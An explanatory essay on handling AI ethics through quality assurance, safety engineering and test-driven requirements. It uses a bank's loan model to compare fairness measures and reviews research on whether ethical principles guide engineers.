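# Treating AI ethics as safety testing and quality assurance

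## What does it mean to treat AI ethics as quality assurance?

AI ethics, as companies practise it, is the work of keeping AI products from wronging the people they affect. Industry usually calls it responsible AI. For years its main tool was the statement of principle, a short document in which a company, government or professional body declares that AI should be fair, transparent or accountable. In *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, Winfield and Jirotka (2018) counted ten sets of principles for robots and AI published by the end of 2017. Seven of them appeared that year, and the ten included Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In 2021, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that there were more than 400 policy documents on responsible AI.

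Another approach takes its methods from factories and aviation. Its supporters, who include engineers, ethicists and managers, want a firm to handle ethical failings the way it already handles defects and accidents. People write requirements, run tests and keep records, and somebody signs off before the product is released. Shneiderman regards principles as a useful foundation, but thinks software teams working to deadlines "want clear guidance about what to do today". His fifteen recommendations cover teams (audit trails, bias testing), companies (internal review boards, reports of near misses) and outside bodies such as auditors and insurers. People dispute whether these routines guide engineers better than principles do, and whether they benefit anybody outside the firm.

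### A lender's model

A bank that lends to households might train a model on its past loans. For each new application, the model uses the person's income, debts, job history and payment record to estimate the chance that they will fail to repay. The bank refuses the loan if the estimate is above a certain cutoff and approves it otherwise.

Now suppose the engineer who builds the model has one ethical instruction, "be fair". She might delete the applicant's sex from the data. She might adjust the model until it approves men and women at the same rate. Or she might make sure that, among people who would repay, men and women have the same chance of a loan. Each approach has its defenders, and the approaches can conflict. Deleting the column is the easiest and probably the worst, because other data, such as a break in someone's job history, can stand in for sex. *What We Know about Responsible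 AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI products. In one of those studies, from 2022, participants who wanted to reduce bias simply removed or ignored sensitive features.

Under quality assurance, the engineer might get a requirement that, among applicants who would repay, the model approves women and men at nearly the same rate. Engineers test the finished model on 10,000 past loans that customers repaid and that were kept out of training. The model fails if the approval rates differ by more than three percentage points. The test record lists the model version, the data, the date, the result and who ran the test. The head of lending decides whether to release the model and must give written reasons for releasing one that fails. Some researchers would have the bank write the test before it trains any model, an approach known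 as test-driven ethics.

Suppose 4,000 of the test loans went to women and 6,000 to men. The model would approve 3,320 of the women, or 83%, and 5,280 of the men, or 88%. The gap is five percentage points and the limit is three, so the model fails. The engineer can find this out in an afternoon without first working out what justice requires.

The bank still had to make ethical judgements when it wrote the requirement. It chose the three-point limit, the comparison by sex and the decision to look only at people who repay. It also made a statistical compromise, since a bank learns who repays only from the people it lends to. The procedure moves the interpreting from one engineer to an earlier meeting, where the bank's lawyers, its managers and perhaps its customers can argue about it.

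### Assurance, control and safety

A principle states a value. A requirement states what a product must do or avoid, clearly enough that two people could agree on whether the product meets it. A test is a procedure for checking whether the product meets the requirement.

Running the fairness test on the finished loan model is quality control, which means inspecting the product. Quality assurance governs the process around it. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Quality assurance* entry gives the definition from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the international standard for quality vocabulary: the part of quality management "focused on providing confidence that quality requirements will be fulfilled". (According to BSI's *What is BS EN ISO 9000 Quality management*, a 2026 edition has since replaced that one and changed some of its definitions.) Confidence matters because, as *Quality Assurance*,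 a page by the consultancy Transition Support, explains, customers and managers cannot oversee the work themselves and have to trust the process that produced it. The bank's directors will not read the model's code and the applicant will never see it, but they can reasonably ask who chose the requirement, where the test data came from, whether every new version goes through the test and what happens when one fails.

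A firm can have quality control without quality assurance. For example, a conscientious engineer might run fairness tests because the question bothers her, but the testing stops when she changes jobs. This was roughly the state of the industry a few years ago. In the early studies that Deng and colleagues review, developers found biases by accident or began informal checks after casual conversations at work, while many studies since 2023 describe established in-house procedures. Most of this evidence comes from practitioners' accounts of their own work, but the trend is fairly consistent.

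Safety engineering looks for ways a system could cause harm, including ways that involve no malfunction. Suppose a lending model approves a man's loan because it correctly predicts that he will repay. He does, but only by falling behind on his rent, and he loses his flat. The prediction was accurate and the model passed its fairness test. A quality inspector would have nothing to report, because the product met its requirements. A safety engineer would have asked beforehand who could be harmed by a loan that goes exactly as planned, and might have added a check on what the borrower can afford.

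Safety researchers took a long time to think this way, as Hallamaa and Kalliokoski (2022) show in *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics*. Accident investigators first blamed faulty machinery. After the Second World War, as machines became more reliable, they turned their attention to the human operator. After disasters at nuclear plants and chemical factories in the 1980s, they began to examine the organisation, and more recently researchers have studied the whole system of people, rules and equipment. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski think that many codes of AI ethics are still at an early stage of this history, addressing the individual engineer and relying on good character. They also observe that safety studies have an ethical aim, even though they rarely discuss ethics.

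AI ethics and safety testing already overlap in a few places. British Standard BS 8611, a 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots, covers "ethical hazards" such as deception, addiction, loss of privacy and unemployment. Designers who follow it assess and reduce these hazards much as they would a physical risk such as a crushed hand. Winfield and Jirotka recommend using it to assess the ethical risks of new products.

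Procedural regularity means applying the same rules and steps, fixed in advance and open to checking, in every case. The bank has it if it uses the same model version and cutoff for every applicant and an outsider could confirm this. Cryptography can make that confirmation possible even when the model stays secret. Procedural regularity concerns only how the bank applies its rules, so the rules themselves could still be bad.

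### Winfield's comparison with Total Quality Management

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at the University of the West of England, made the comparison with manufacturing most directly in a May 2021 talk, Robohub's *Ethics is the new Quality* (2021). In the early 1970s, Winfield had worked in a filthy machine shop where metal shavings covered the walkways and someone suffered a minor injury almost daily. British cars of the period were often well designed but badly built, and buyers noticed that Japanese cars, though less stylish, were much more reliable.

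Winfield credits Total Quality Management (TQM) with rescuing the machine shops. Under TQM, everyone in a firm, from the chief executive to the cleaners, shares responsibility for quality and continually suggests small improvements. British manufacturers had to learn that appointing a quality inspector would not be enough.

With Marina Jirotka, Winfield had earlier proposed five pillars of ethical governance, by which they mean the processes, culture and values that keep an organisation's conduct to a high standard:

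1. Publish an ethical code of conduct, and give employees a safe way to raise concerns.
2. Train everyone in ethics and responsible innovation, without exception.
3. Practise responsible innovation, which includes consulting the people a product may affect, assessing the ethical risks of every new product and acting on the findings.
4. Be open about how all this works, for example in an annual transparency report.
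5. Really value ethical governance, or as the talk has it, really believe in ethics.

Winfield had also founded a company in the 1980s that supplied software to Motorola under its quality programme. When he returned to the pillars in 2021, he realised that replacing "ethics" with "quality management" turned the list into a description of good practice in total quality management (TQM), including the requirement that people believe in it. This led to his slogan that ethics is the new quality, and his warning that nobody can "inspect in" either one.

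The warning makes sense in a factory, where an inspector at the end of the line can throw out bad parts but the lathe keeps cutting them. The bank's fairness test has the same limit. It catches the five-point gap, but the cause may be a decision made months earlier, such as which past loans to train on or whether to treat a missed payment during maternity leave as a warning sign. Deng and colleagues find that existing tools and processes focus on a model's outputs and offer little support for earlier stages, such as data labelling. Winfield's argument therefore also counts against a version of the quality approach in which a company buys a fairness toolkit, appoints an ethics officer and does nothing more. He accepts that an ethics officer or board can help, but doubts that either is enough.

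The talk is weak evidence. It offers an analogy with one industry's history and the experience of someone who lived through it, but it does not measure whether AI companies with the five pillars behave better than those without. In 2018 Winfield asked readers of his blog for examples of good ethical governance, and none of the several replies nominated an AI company, which is only suggestive. The fifth pillar is especially hard to audit because, as Winfield and Jirotka admit, sincerity is hard to demonstrate. An auditor can confirm that the bank published its code and trained its staff, but will find it much harder to confirm that the bank was sincere.

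The idea that quality and ethics belong together predates current concerns about AI. Pace (1999), in *The Ethical Implications of Quality*, examined total quality management from four ethical perspectives and concluded that poor quality is unethical on all four. Fisscher and Nijhof (2005), in *Implications of business ethics for quality management*, argued that firms reach the highest quality only when they combine control of processes with personal care, which is close to Winfield's point about belief. More recently, the 2026 revision of ISO 9001, the standard against which firms certify their quality systems, added quality culture and ethical behaviour to its requirements, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. But ANSI describes the revision as mostly editorial, and the new material concerns leadership and staff awareness, so a bank could comply without ever testing a loan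 model.

In a note to the talk, Winfield acknowledges that the analogy fails in one respect, because competition forced manufacturers to adopt TQM but the biggest AI companies face no such pressure. He concludes that regulation is "both necessary and inevitable".

AI companies compete fiercely, but Shneiderman describes their markets as rewarding speed, clarity and performance, and a fairness test can delay a launch. Car defects also fall on the buyer, who can choose another make next time. When a bank's loan model wrongly refuses a woman, she bears the harm, but she will probably never learn that a fairer model would have approved her, and the bank loses no existing customer. Still, Winfield's note may be a little too bleak. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which work on explaining a model's decisions won support inside companies once customers asked for it, and they report that firms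 write policies and create roles in anticipation of regulation. These pressures seem weaker than the competition British Leyland faced from Japanese carmakers.

### What would count as evidence

People who recommend quality assurance for AI ethics tend to say that it works. This could mean that engineers can tell from the guidance what to do next (actionability), that they do it and product decisions change (uptake), or that the people affected suffer less harm (outcome). Guidance can easily achieve one of these without the next. The bank's engineer may understand the fairness test perfectly, but the head of lending may waive it because a rival is about to launch. Or the bank may run the test and close the gap it finds, but women may fare no better than before because branch staff overrule the model whenever an applicant seems risky to them.

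Actionability is the easiest to study. One could give some engineers the words "be fair" and others the full requirement with its threshold, hand everyone the same loan model, and see whether they arrive at a next step, whether they agree on it and whether it is sensible. The last check is needed because people can find a next step without understanding it. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, and then used the ones they picked to justify the model. Procedures can also be unclear. More than 100 of the 161 papers in the review report that the available aids, including tools and processes, are too abstract for real projects.

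Measuring uptake requires records from working product teams that show whether the test ran on every release, how often a model failed, and whether the failure delayed or changed anything. Ideally, researchers would compare teams that have the procedure with similar teams that don't. Interviews are a poor substitute, since people may describe the official process more readily than the times everybody skipped it, yet 106 of the studies in the review used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Committees and documents aren't enough to show uptake either. Deng and colleagues warn of symbolic compliance, in which a firm sets up the committees and fills in the documents without changing its practices.

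Outcome evidence has to come from the applicants, such as how many creditworthy people the bank refused or how many borrowers fell behind on their rent. It also needs a comparison, because borrowers do better when the economy does, even if the bank's procedure has no effect. The bank could introduce its procedure in some regions a year before the others and compare how results change in each. Research of this kind is scarce. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications on 27 tools and found that most evaluations looked at usability, often in small laboratory studies. Few looked at effectiveness, which the paper defines as a causal link between using the tool and getting the intended result. This definition includes both uptake (changes in how developers work) and outcome (changes in what happens afterwards). The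 paper points to education as a field that has faced similar difficulties and made some progress. There, the US Department of Education set up a clearing house to judge the evidence for new teaching methods.

They also concede that measures may not exist yet for many ethical goals. Even in the loan example, which is easier than most, the bank can count the borrowers who repaid but not the people who never got a loan and would have repaid. To estimate that number, it would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants its model rejects and accept the losses.

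## Do ethical principles fail to guide engineers?

The case for quality assurance rests partly on the claim that companies have tried principles and that principles have failed. This is partly right, since an engineer told only to "be fair" still has most of the work to do. But much of what critics blame on principles is the fault of the firms and professions that adopt them, which would cause the same problems for a fairness test.

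### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Many later critics build on *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019). By then at least 84 initiatives had published statements of AI ethics, and many had converged on something close to the four principles of medical ethics: respect people's autonomy, avoid harm, do good and be just. In the medical approach, which ethicists call principlism, doctors and ethics committees work out what each principle requires in a particular case and weigh the principles against each other. Principlism has done fairly well in medicine, but Mittelstadt thinks the resemblance is misleading because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

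One difference between medicine and AI development is that medicine has a common aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. An engineer who builds a bank's loan model has no equivalent of a patient. She owes her duties to her employer, which owes its own to its shareholders, and neither has a special duty to the loan applicant. Mittelstadt considers the objection that hospitals have budgets and drug companies have shareholders too. He answers that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to those pressures. This is a good answer, but it credits regulators, rather than the four principles, with protecting patients.

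Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code of ethics, from 1847, was paternalistic, and the profession came to respect patients' autonomy only gradually, often after terrible abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazis' experiments on people, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared history. They may also never learn what happened to the people their systems affected.

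Medicine has developed ways of turning principles into practice over its history. Review boards and professional bodies have already done much of the thinking behind the hospital policies and precedents that doctors follow, so a doctor treating a patient rarely reasons from "do no harm". In AI, somebody has to turn the principle into a more specific norm and the norm into a technical requirement, and each step requires a new ethical judgement. Almost everyone agrees that a loan model should be fair, but that doesn't justify a limit of three percentage points on the gap between women and men, so the bank has to defend the limit separately.

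The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit or lose her licence. A professional body can at most expel a software engineer, and in most countries she can still go on building loan models. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) which found that merely having a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

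The lack of a common aim and the lack of accountability are faults of institutions. If the bank owes applicants nothing and nobody can punish it, the head of lending can waive a failed fairness test as easily as ignore a principle. The missing history and methods are mostly institutional faults too, but they also expose a weakness in the principles themselves. Fairness is what philosophers call an essentially contested concept. Reasonable people hold incompatible views of what it means, and they may not notice until somebody builds something. A written requirement brings their disagreement into the open without settling it, because anyone who objects to the three-point limit can see it. This is probably the best reason to want a written requirement.

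Sethi argues in *Rules, Principles and the Added Value of Best Practice* that principles can suit the complicated settings of health research, but that researchers often need further guidance.

Mittelstadt's remedies only partly overlap with quality assurance. He wants documentation of models and datasets, transparent ethical review and independent audits, and he suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. But he warns against treating ethical problems as design flaws, because engineers may simplify a hard question until a computer can handle it and then mistake the simple version for the original. He writes that "ethics is a process, not a destination," a view that supporters of quality assurance could also accept.

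Companies have since set up some of the procedures he asked for. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes developers' programmes of risk management, benchmarks and incident reports, but also reports a persistent gap between principles and practice. The works it cites for the gap date from 2021 to 2024, so it may miss recent improvements. Even so, the reported gap is a reason to doubt that adding procedures is enough.

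### The ACM code experiment

Critics of principles can also cite an experiment. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, offers its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code works that way in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, a study of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

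Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. Roughly half of them, chosen at random, learned that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture. They saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The others learned only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the culture.

Everyone then read 11 vignettes, which are short descriptions of a dilemma, and for each one chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Most came from questions that developers had posted on an online forum, on topics such as collecting users' data or being honest with a customer. Two were similar to cases in the news. In one, the developer could take company data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. The other resembled Dieselgate, the scandal in which Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions only when they detected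 an inspection.

The code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, among students or professionals. On the hard drive question, 84% of professionals chose to stay late, whether or not they had seen the code. On the Dieselgate question, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code were willing to write software that would cheat the test, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not.

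These results are discouraging, but they rule out less than people tend to assume, because the experiment was small. If half of the professionals without the code would choose a given action, a standard calculation shows that the code would have to change that share by about 27 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For the students, the figure is about 35 points. Correcting for 11 separate tests, as McNamara and colleagues did, makes detection even harder. An effect of ten points would be well worth having, and this experiment would probably have missed it.

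Another problem is that the comparison group was also told that their new employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the ACM code adds to a general reminder, not the full effect of ethical guidance. Some participants may have learned the code before the study, since 39 of the professionals already knew that it existed. Participants also reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work when a manager is waiting.

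The experiment is also better evidence about whether engineers follow principles than about whether principles are specific enough to follow. Each vignette supplied two possible next steps, so the experiment did little to test critics' complaint that engineers cannot tell from a principle what to do next. If participants lacked anything, it was a reason to choose the better step. No group received a checklist or a required test, so the result cannot show that a procedure would have worked better.

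*AI Ethics as Applied Ethics* nevertheless takes the experiment to mean that the code had negligible influence on the engineers' work. Murphy-Hill was more careful in a news release from NC State (2018), the university where the researchers were based, saying "we were unable to find any effect". A single brief reading of a code probably does not change decisions dramatically. The experiment did not test years of training or a code that an employer enforces, and the meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites suggests that enforcement matters.

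One finding was positive. When the researchers asked students whether they recognised any news stories, nineteen mentioned Dieselgate, and none of them would have written the cheating software. Twelve of the other 44 would have. This is only a correlation, and the students who knew about Volkswagen may have been more careful to begin with. But it is possible that a memorable case influences people more than a general rule does. Deng, Holstein and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have since pursued this idea. After finding that data scientists at one organisation saw responsible AI as irrelevant to their work, they wrote "sticky stories" for such people, which are accounts of harm meant to be concrete, severe and surprising.

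### Which obstacles could a procedure remove?

Abstract wording is only one of the reasons why guidelines have so little effect. Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of responsible AI in practice*, reviewed the literature and grouped the reasons into five:

1. The principles are too abstract.
2. Developers have to choose between values and reconcile them.
3. Measures of success are hard to define.
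4. The work of building an AI system is scattered across many people and teams.
5. Nobody inside the company argues for ethics or answers for it.

They began with 466 search results and 13 candidate reasons, and kept the reasons that were clearly defined and appeared in at least ten sources. Their list therefore shows which obstacles are commonly cited, but doesn't measure how much damage each one does.

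Of the problems with ethical principles, abstraction is the one that procedures address best. Microsoft's principles include "AI systems should treat all people fairly", which an engineer could interpret in many ways. A requirement that specifies a comparison group and a threshold leaves her much less to interpret.

A procedure can also supply some of the missing measures. A bank can count approvals and missed payments, though it would struggle to measure whether its customers feel respected. Firms without ethical measures rely on the ones they already use, such as accuracy and speed of delivery, so an employee who slows a project down for ethical reasons looks bad at her job. Requiring models to pass the fairness test before release would help a little, because a model that failed would no longer count as finished.

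Procedures can reduce the problem of scattered work but not remove it. Freelancers may label the data for a model and leave no record of how they did it. The bank could require a datasheet, a form that records where a dataset came from, how it was collected and what it is suitable for. It can enforce this for its own data, but it has less control over a supplier who bought the data from somebody else.

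When values conflict, a procedure can determine who takes part in the decision and require them to write down their reasons, but those people still have to choose. For example, a bank that explains its decisions fully may have to reveal something about other customers' data, which would put transparency in conflict with privacy. Powerful groups may also have made many of these choices already. A widely cited survey of AI ethics guidelines published up to April 2019 found none by a body based in Africa.

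Procedures do least to fix the lack of advocacy and accountability. The bank can name the person who signs off on a model, but that does not give her the power to stop a launch. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, notes that people responsible for AI ethics often have unclear mandates when their company leaves ethics out of its performance measures. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster (2025) lists four common barriers: limited power to act, organisational culture, the belief that technology is neutral, and the habit of dividing work into modules, so that each developer sees only one piece. Ruster compares these barriers with a framework that divides the possible points of intervention in a system into four zones. The barriers appear in all four zones, but technical approaches do not cover every zone.

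Ethics washing means using ethical language to look good without changing anything, and critics usually level the charge at ethical principles. According to *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, principles are easy to use this way, but something becomes ethics washing only when people fail to follow through in daily work. A fairness test would also be ethics washing if nobody acted on its results.

### What principles are for

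Defenders of principlism accept many of these criticisms but think the critics expect the wrong thing of principles. They see "do no harm" as a shared starting point for doctors, lawyers and patients to argue about questions such as whether a doctor may help a patient to die. The principle can't settle that question by itself, but the argument can produce specific rules.

*From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) describes how an independent ethics board could turn principles into specific criteria in defence, where mistakes can be lethal. The board's members come from several interested groups. They first decide how detailed their description of an AI system's life, from design to use, needs to be, and then interpret the principles to arrive at the criteria. A bank could use such a board to write its fairness requirement. The principle and the test are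 then parts of the same process, so it makes little sense to ask which works better.

Principles may also shape a profession's culture. Two doctors can both comply with the rule on informed consent, but one who thinks that doctors know best will just get the patient's signature, while one who believes in respecting patients' autonomy will make sure that the patient has understood. The bank's lending staff could treat their test in either way, and principles might influence which one they choose. Principles might also help when no rule applies. Suppose the bank starts using its loan model to set credit limits for existing customers. The fairness requirement covers only new loans, so the engineer has nothing to test against, but if she takes fairness seriously she will notice that she has a problem.

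This argument is plausible, and the ACM experiment does not count against it, because nobody expects a culture to change during one questionnaire. But it relies heavily on the example of medicine, where hospitals, licensing boards and courts supported the principles. In AI, principles would have to change the culture with much less support. Principles also conflict with each other. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on the ethics of AI agents for software engineers, points out that engineers generally know the principles but can still be stuck when this happens. Quality assurance has the same problem, because two requirements can also conflict.

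### Is there a gap to bridge?

Almost everyone in this debate talks about a gap between principles and practice, and offers a toolkit or framework to bridge it. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, think this metaphor is part of the problem. It suggests that principles and practices are separate, that people move in a straight line from one to the other, and that neither changes. But when Ruster and Davis studied three startups that had AI products and were working on their principles, they found that principles and practices developed together, in no fixed order, and that the values changed with time and circumstances.

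Three startups are a small and unusual sample, because the people who write a startup's principles may well sit next to the people who write its code. In a large bank, the board may adopt principles that the modelling team never discusses, and "gap" seems a fair word for that. Still, the criticism identifies a real risk for quality assurance. A bank that thinks its requirement has closed the gap between principles and practice will not go back and ask whether the requirement was right.

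*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) extends this criticism using interviews with 14 people who design or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. They included police, researchers, and people from companies and survivor-support organisations. Nearly everyone in this field wants to stop exploitation, so greed and indifference cannot easily explain its ethical lapses. But people in different institutions recognised different problems as ethical ones. Investigators tend to care about detection and evidence, while staff at support organisations tend to care about the survivor's safety.

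Many of the important choices looked technical rather than ethical. Developers have to decide, for example, which features of an online advertisement suggest trafficking. Some of the features they use also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work, so a poor choice can send the police to the wrong person. The bank makes a similar choice when it decides what counts as failing to repay. If one late payment is enough, the model will learn to rate people with irregular wages as higher risks. A fairness test that uses the same definition will not reveal the problem.

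The interviews cannot show how common this is, but the lesson for quality assurance is fairly clear. A requirement can cover only the harms that somebody noticed when writing it, so it matters a great deal who takes part in writing it. *The Narrowing of Values*, from the University of Helsinki, argues that putting any principle into action narrows it, because nobody can do everything the principle might suggest. It therefore offers a useful test, which is how easily people can reverse the narrowing and whether complaints from outsiders have any effect. By this test, a bank that reviews its three-point limit every year and hears from rejected applicants is doing much better than one that never reviews the same limit.

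In *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, Herzog and Blank (2024) object to the demand for clearly actionable rules, at least when companies make it to speed up adoption or win trust. They also object to handing the problem to outside ethics experts. They argue that both approaches are likely to reduce ethics to another technical task, in which developers implement a rule and nobody asks whether it makes sense or whether the product should exist. Herzog and Blank want developers to reflect on ethics together with people who have first-hand knowledge of the subject, and they accept that this takes support, such as shared platforms that bring the different groups together.

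Herzog and Blank are right that a bank may be tempted to choose the fairness measure that is easiest to compute and then describe the model as fair. But collective reflection can also fail, because the discussion can end with the engineer still not knowing what to build. It is also expensive. The German medical AI programme that funded their work spent about €11 million on nine research projects and four platforms. Most firms will do something cheaper, and then a definite rule that people can criticise may well be better than a vague conversation. Their objection is strongest against a bank that skips the discussion and copies its threshold from somebody else.

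### Borrowing from safety research

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski offer a way to reconcile the two sides in *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics*. They reject the idea that an engineer can start with a principle and deduce what to do. Their evidence comes from bioethics, the study of ethical problems in medicine and the life sciences. Bioethicists often recommend the same thing in a case even when they hold opposed moral theories, and those who share a theory sometimes disagree. Their recommendations evidently do not follow from theory alone.

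In the 1980s, some bioethicists proposed starting from cases. But a description of a case isn't enough to establish what anyone ought to do, so they still needed principles of some kind. Many settled on reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls that involves going back and forth between principles, facts and judgements about particular cases, adjusting each until they fit together. A bank could do this with its fairness requirement. If its model meets the requirement but keeps refusing women who have just returned from maternity leave, the bank can take this as evidence against the requirement.

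Hallamaa and Kalliokoski think that safety research already takes roughly this practical approach. Safety researchers expect people to make mistakes, study what went wrong and change the system. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski suggest that many problems in AI ethics would be easier to handle as questions about risk and about whether a project achieves its intended effect. They recommend a planning method called theory of change, which the evaluation researcher Carol Weiss named in 1995. A team starts with the result it wants, works backwards to what must happen first, and writes down its assumptions.

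Suppose the bank wants to refuse fewer women who would have repaid. For this to happen, the model must approve them at a higher rate, branch staff must follow the model, and women must still apply. The fairness test checks only the model. Writing out the other assumptions shows the bank that it also needs to record how often staff overrule the model and whether fewer women are applying. The exercise takes about an afternoon and connects uptake to outcome, which neither a list of principles nor a test does on its own.

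The proposal gives engineers familiar methods and a concrete task, while defenders of principles still help decide which results are worth wanting. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski have not tested it, however, and one part looks optimistic. They hope to make decent conduct profitable, as safety researchers did for safety by translating its neglect into financial losses. But a factory owner bears the loss when the factory burns down, whereas a bank loses little when it wrongly refuses someone, unless a regulator or court makes it pay.

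They also describe a danger that applies to their own proposal. As bioethics became established, hospitals and drug companies hired bioethicists, and critics complained that these employees suggested small improvements to the system when they should have been challenging it. The staff of an AI safety department could do the same.

The analogy with safety is weakest where people disagree about what counts as harm. Safety engineers rarely have to debate whether a crushed hand is an injury, but the bank's staff may disagree about whether a five-point gap in approval rates is unjust, and they will have to settle that before they can write a test for it.

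## How does an ethical requirement become a test?

One principle can lead to several different tests. The bank chose to limit the gap between women and men who would repay. It could have written another requirement that was just as clear and easy to check, and the same model might have got a different result.

### Test-driven ethics

Programmers who practise test-driven development write a test before the code it checks. The test fails until they write code that passes it, and then joins a library of tests that run again whenever anyone changes the software. *Test-Driven Ethics for Machine Learning*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, proposes something similar for ethics. It agrees with Mittelstadt that principles are hard to apply, but keeps them as a starting point. A team would treat each new version of a model as a hypothesis about its ethical effects and test that hypothesis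 strictly. For every version, the team would write tests, discuss the results and audit the process.

The team begins with tests for a single principle, since covering every principle at once would be daunting, and adds other principles in later versions. Each principle needs several tests. For the fairness of a credit-scoring system, the article suggests asking whether women and men get approved at the same rate, whether the system improves the position of the worst off, whether the firm obtained its data without deception, and whether it uses the system for a just purpose. Some software libraries compute fairness measures, and others generate artificial applicants so that a team can see how the model treats different groups. But the article overstates what software can do when it says that Google's Fairness Indicators library calculates measures for all four ideas of fairness, because no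 library can determine from a table of loan decisions whether the bank deceived the people whose data it holds.

The article also recommends ethnography, which here means watching how people and institutions use the system. An observer in one of the bank's branches might notice staff overruling the model.

Next, the team takes the results to everyone with a stake in the system, including developers, managers, shareholders and customers. This step is meant to include marginalised groups too, so that powerful people's interests don't dominate. After release, the firm records its decisions, considers how well the process worked, and looks for new laws, new test data or changes in how people use the product. It uses what it learns to shape the tests for the next version.

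In ordinary software testing, a programmer responds to a failed test by fixing the code. Here, people discuss the result. The authors propose this because nobody can fully anticipate what a model will do once it is part of people's lives, several tests of one principle will probably give mixed results, and ethical standards change. They draw on discourse ethics, a philosophical approach in which people work out what is right by reasoning with each other, without assuming that one of them already has the correct answer. If the loan model showed a five-point gap, the bank's staff and customers would ask what caused it, what a remedy would cost and whether this was the right gap to measure.

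The Communications of the ACM article is less helpful on how the discussion ends. The hoped-for result is "a defensible compromise at each iteration", but the article gives nobody the job of deciding. It also allows the goals to change, for example from one fairness measure to another. This is sensible if the bank has learned something from its customers, but the bank might also switch measures because its model failed the first one. A simple safeguard, which applies procedural regularity to the tests themselves, would be to fix the tests and limits for each version before training it and let the discussion change them only for the next version.

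The authors admit that their method brings "significant costs". Writing the tests, monitoring the model and auditing the results are difficult and expensive, every test adds to the requirements that developers must meet, and the discussions take time and a lot of coordination. They reply that a firm that ignores ethical problems will have to answer for them later, and that developers have already adapted to the burden of test-driven development. The first reply holds only where somebody does hold firms to account. The second is weaker because ordinary tests help a programmer catch her own mistakes sooner, while most of the benefit of an ethical test goes to other people, such as loan applicants. The article doesn't report a trial of the method, so nobody can yet tell whether the benefits justify the effort and expense.

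### One loan model, five measures

The bank now compares two groups of 1,000 applicants. In group A, 600 people would repay a loan. The model approves 480 of them, and also 80 of the 400 who would not repay. In group B, 400 people would repay. The model approves 320 of them, and also 120 of the 600 who would not. (No real bank would have all these figures.)

Valença and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Fairness Across Fields*, list the most common fairness measures, and five of them compare groups:

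| Measure | What must be equal in both groups | Group A | Group B | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Approval rate among people who would repay | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Predictive equality | Approval rate among people who would not repay | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Both of the rates above | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Yes |
| Demographic parity | Approval rate among all applicants | 56% | 44% | No |
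| Predictive parity | Share of approved applicants who repay | 86% | 73% | No |

The model fully satisfies equal opportunity, the measure the bank chose for women and men. It also satisfies the stricter measure of equalised odds. But it approves 560 people from group A and 440 from group B, a ratio of 0.79. American employment guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a warning sign of discrimination in hiring. A bank that applied this threshold to its loans would have to flag the model.

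The conflict is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of those people whom the model approves, and *f* the share of the other people whom it approves. The group's overall approval rate is then

*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The approval rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 for group A and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 for group B. Equalised odds requires *t* and *f* to be the same in both groups, so the approval rates differ by the difference in *p* multiplied by (*t* − *f*), which here is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The difference disappears only if the groups repay at the same rate, or if the model is useless because it approves good and bad risks equally often.

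Predictive parity fails for a similar reason. The share of approved applicants who repay is *p* × *t* divided by the approval rate, or 480 out of 560 in group A and 320 out of 440 in group B. When both groups have the same *t* and *f*, this share is higher in the group where a larger proportion of applicants would repay, unless the model approves no one who would default.

A more accurate model would not solve the problem. A perfect one would approve everybody who would repay and nobody else, so it would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a wider gap than before. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) cites an impossibility theorem that the definitions of fairness can all hold only if the algorithm is perfect and the groups are identical. The five measures in the table can all hold under a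 slightly weaker condition, but the two groups must at least repay at the same rate.

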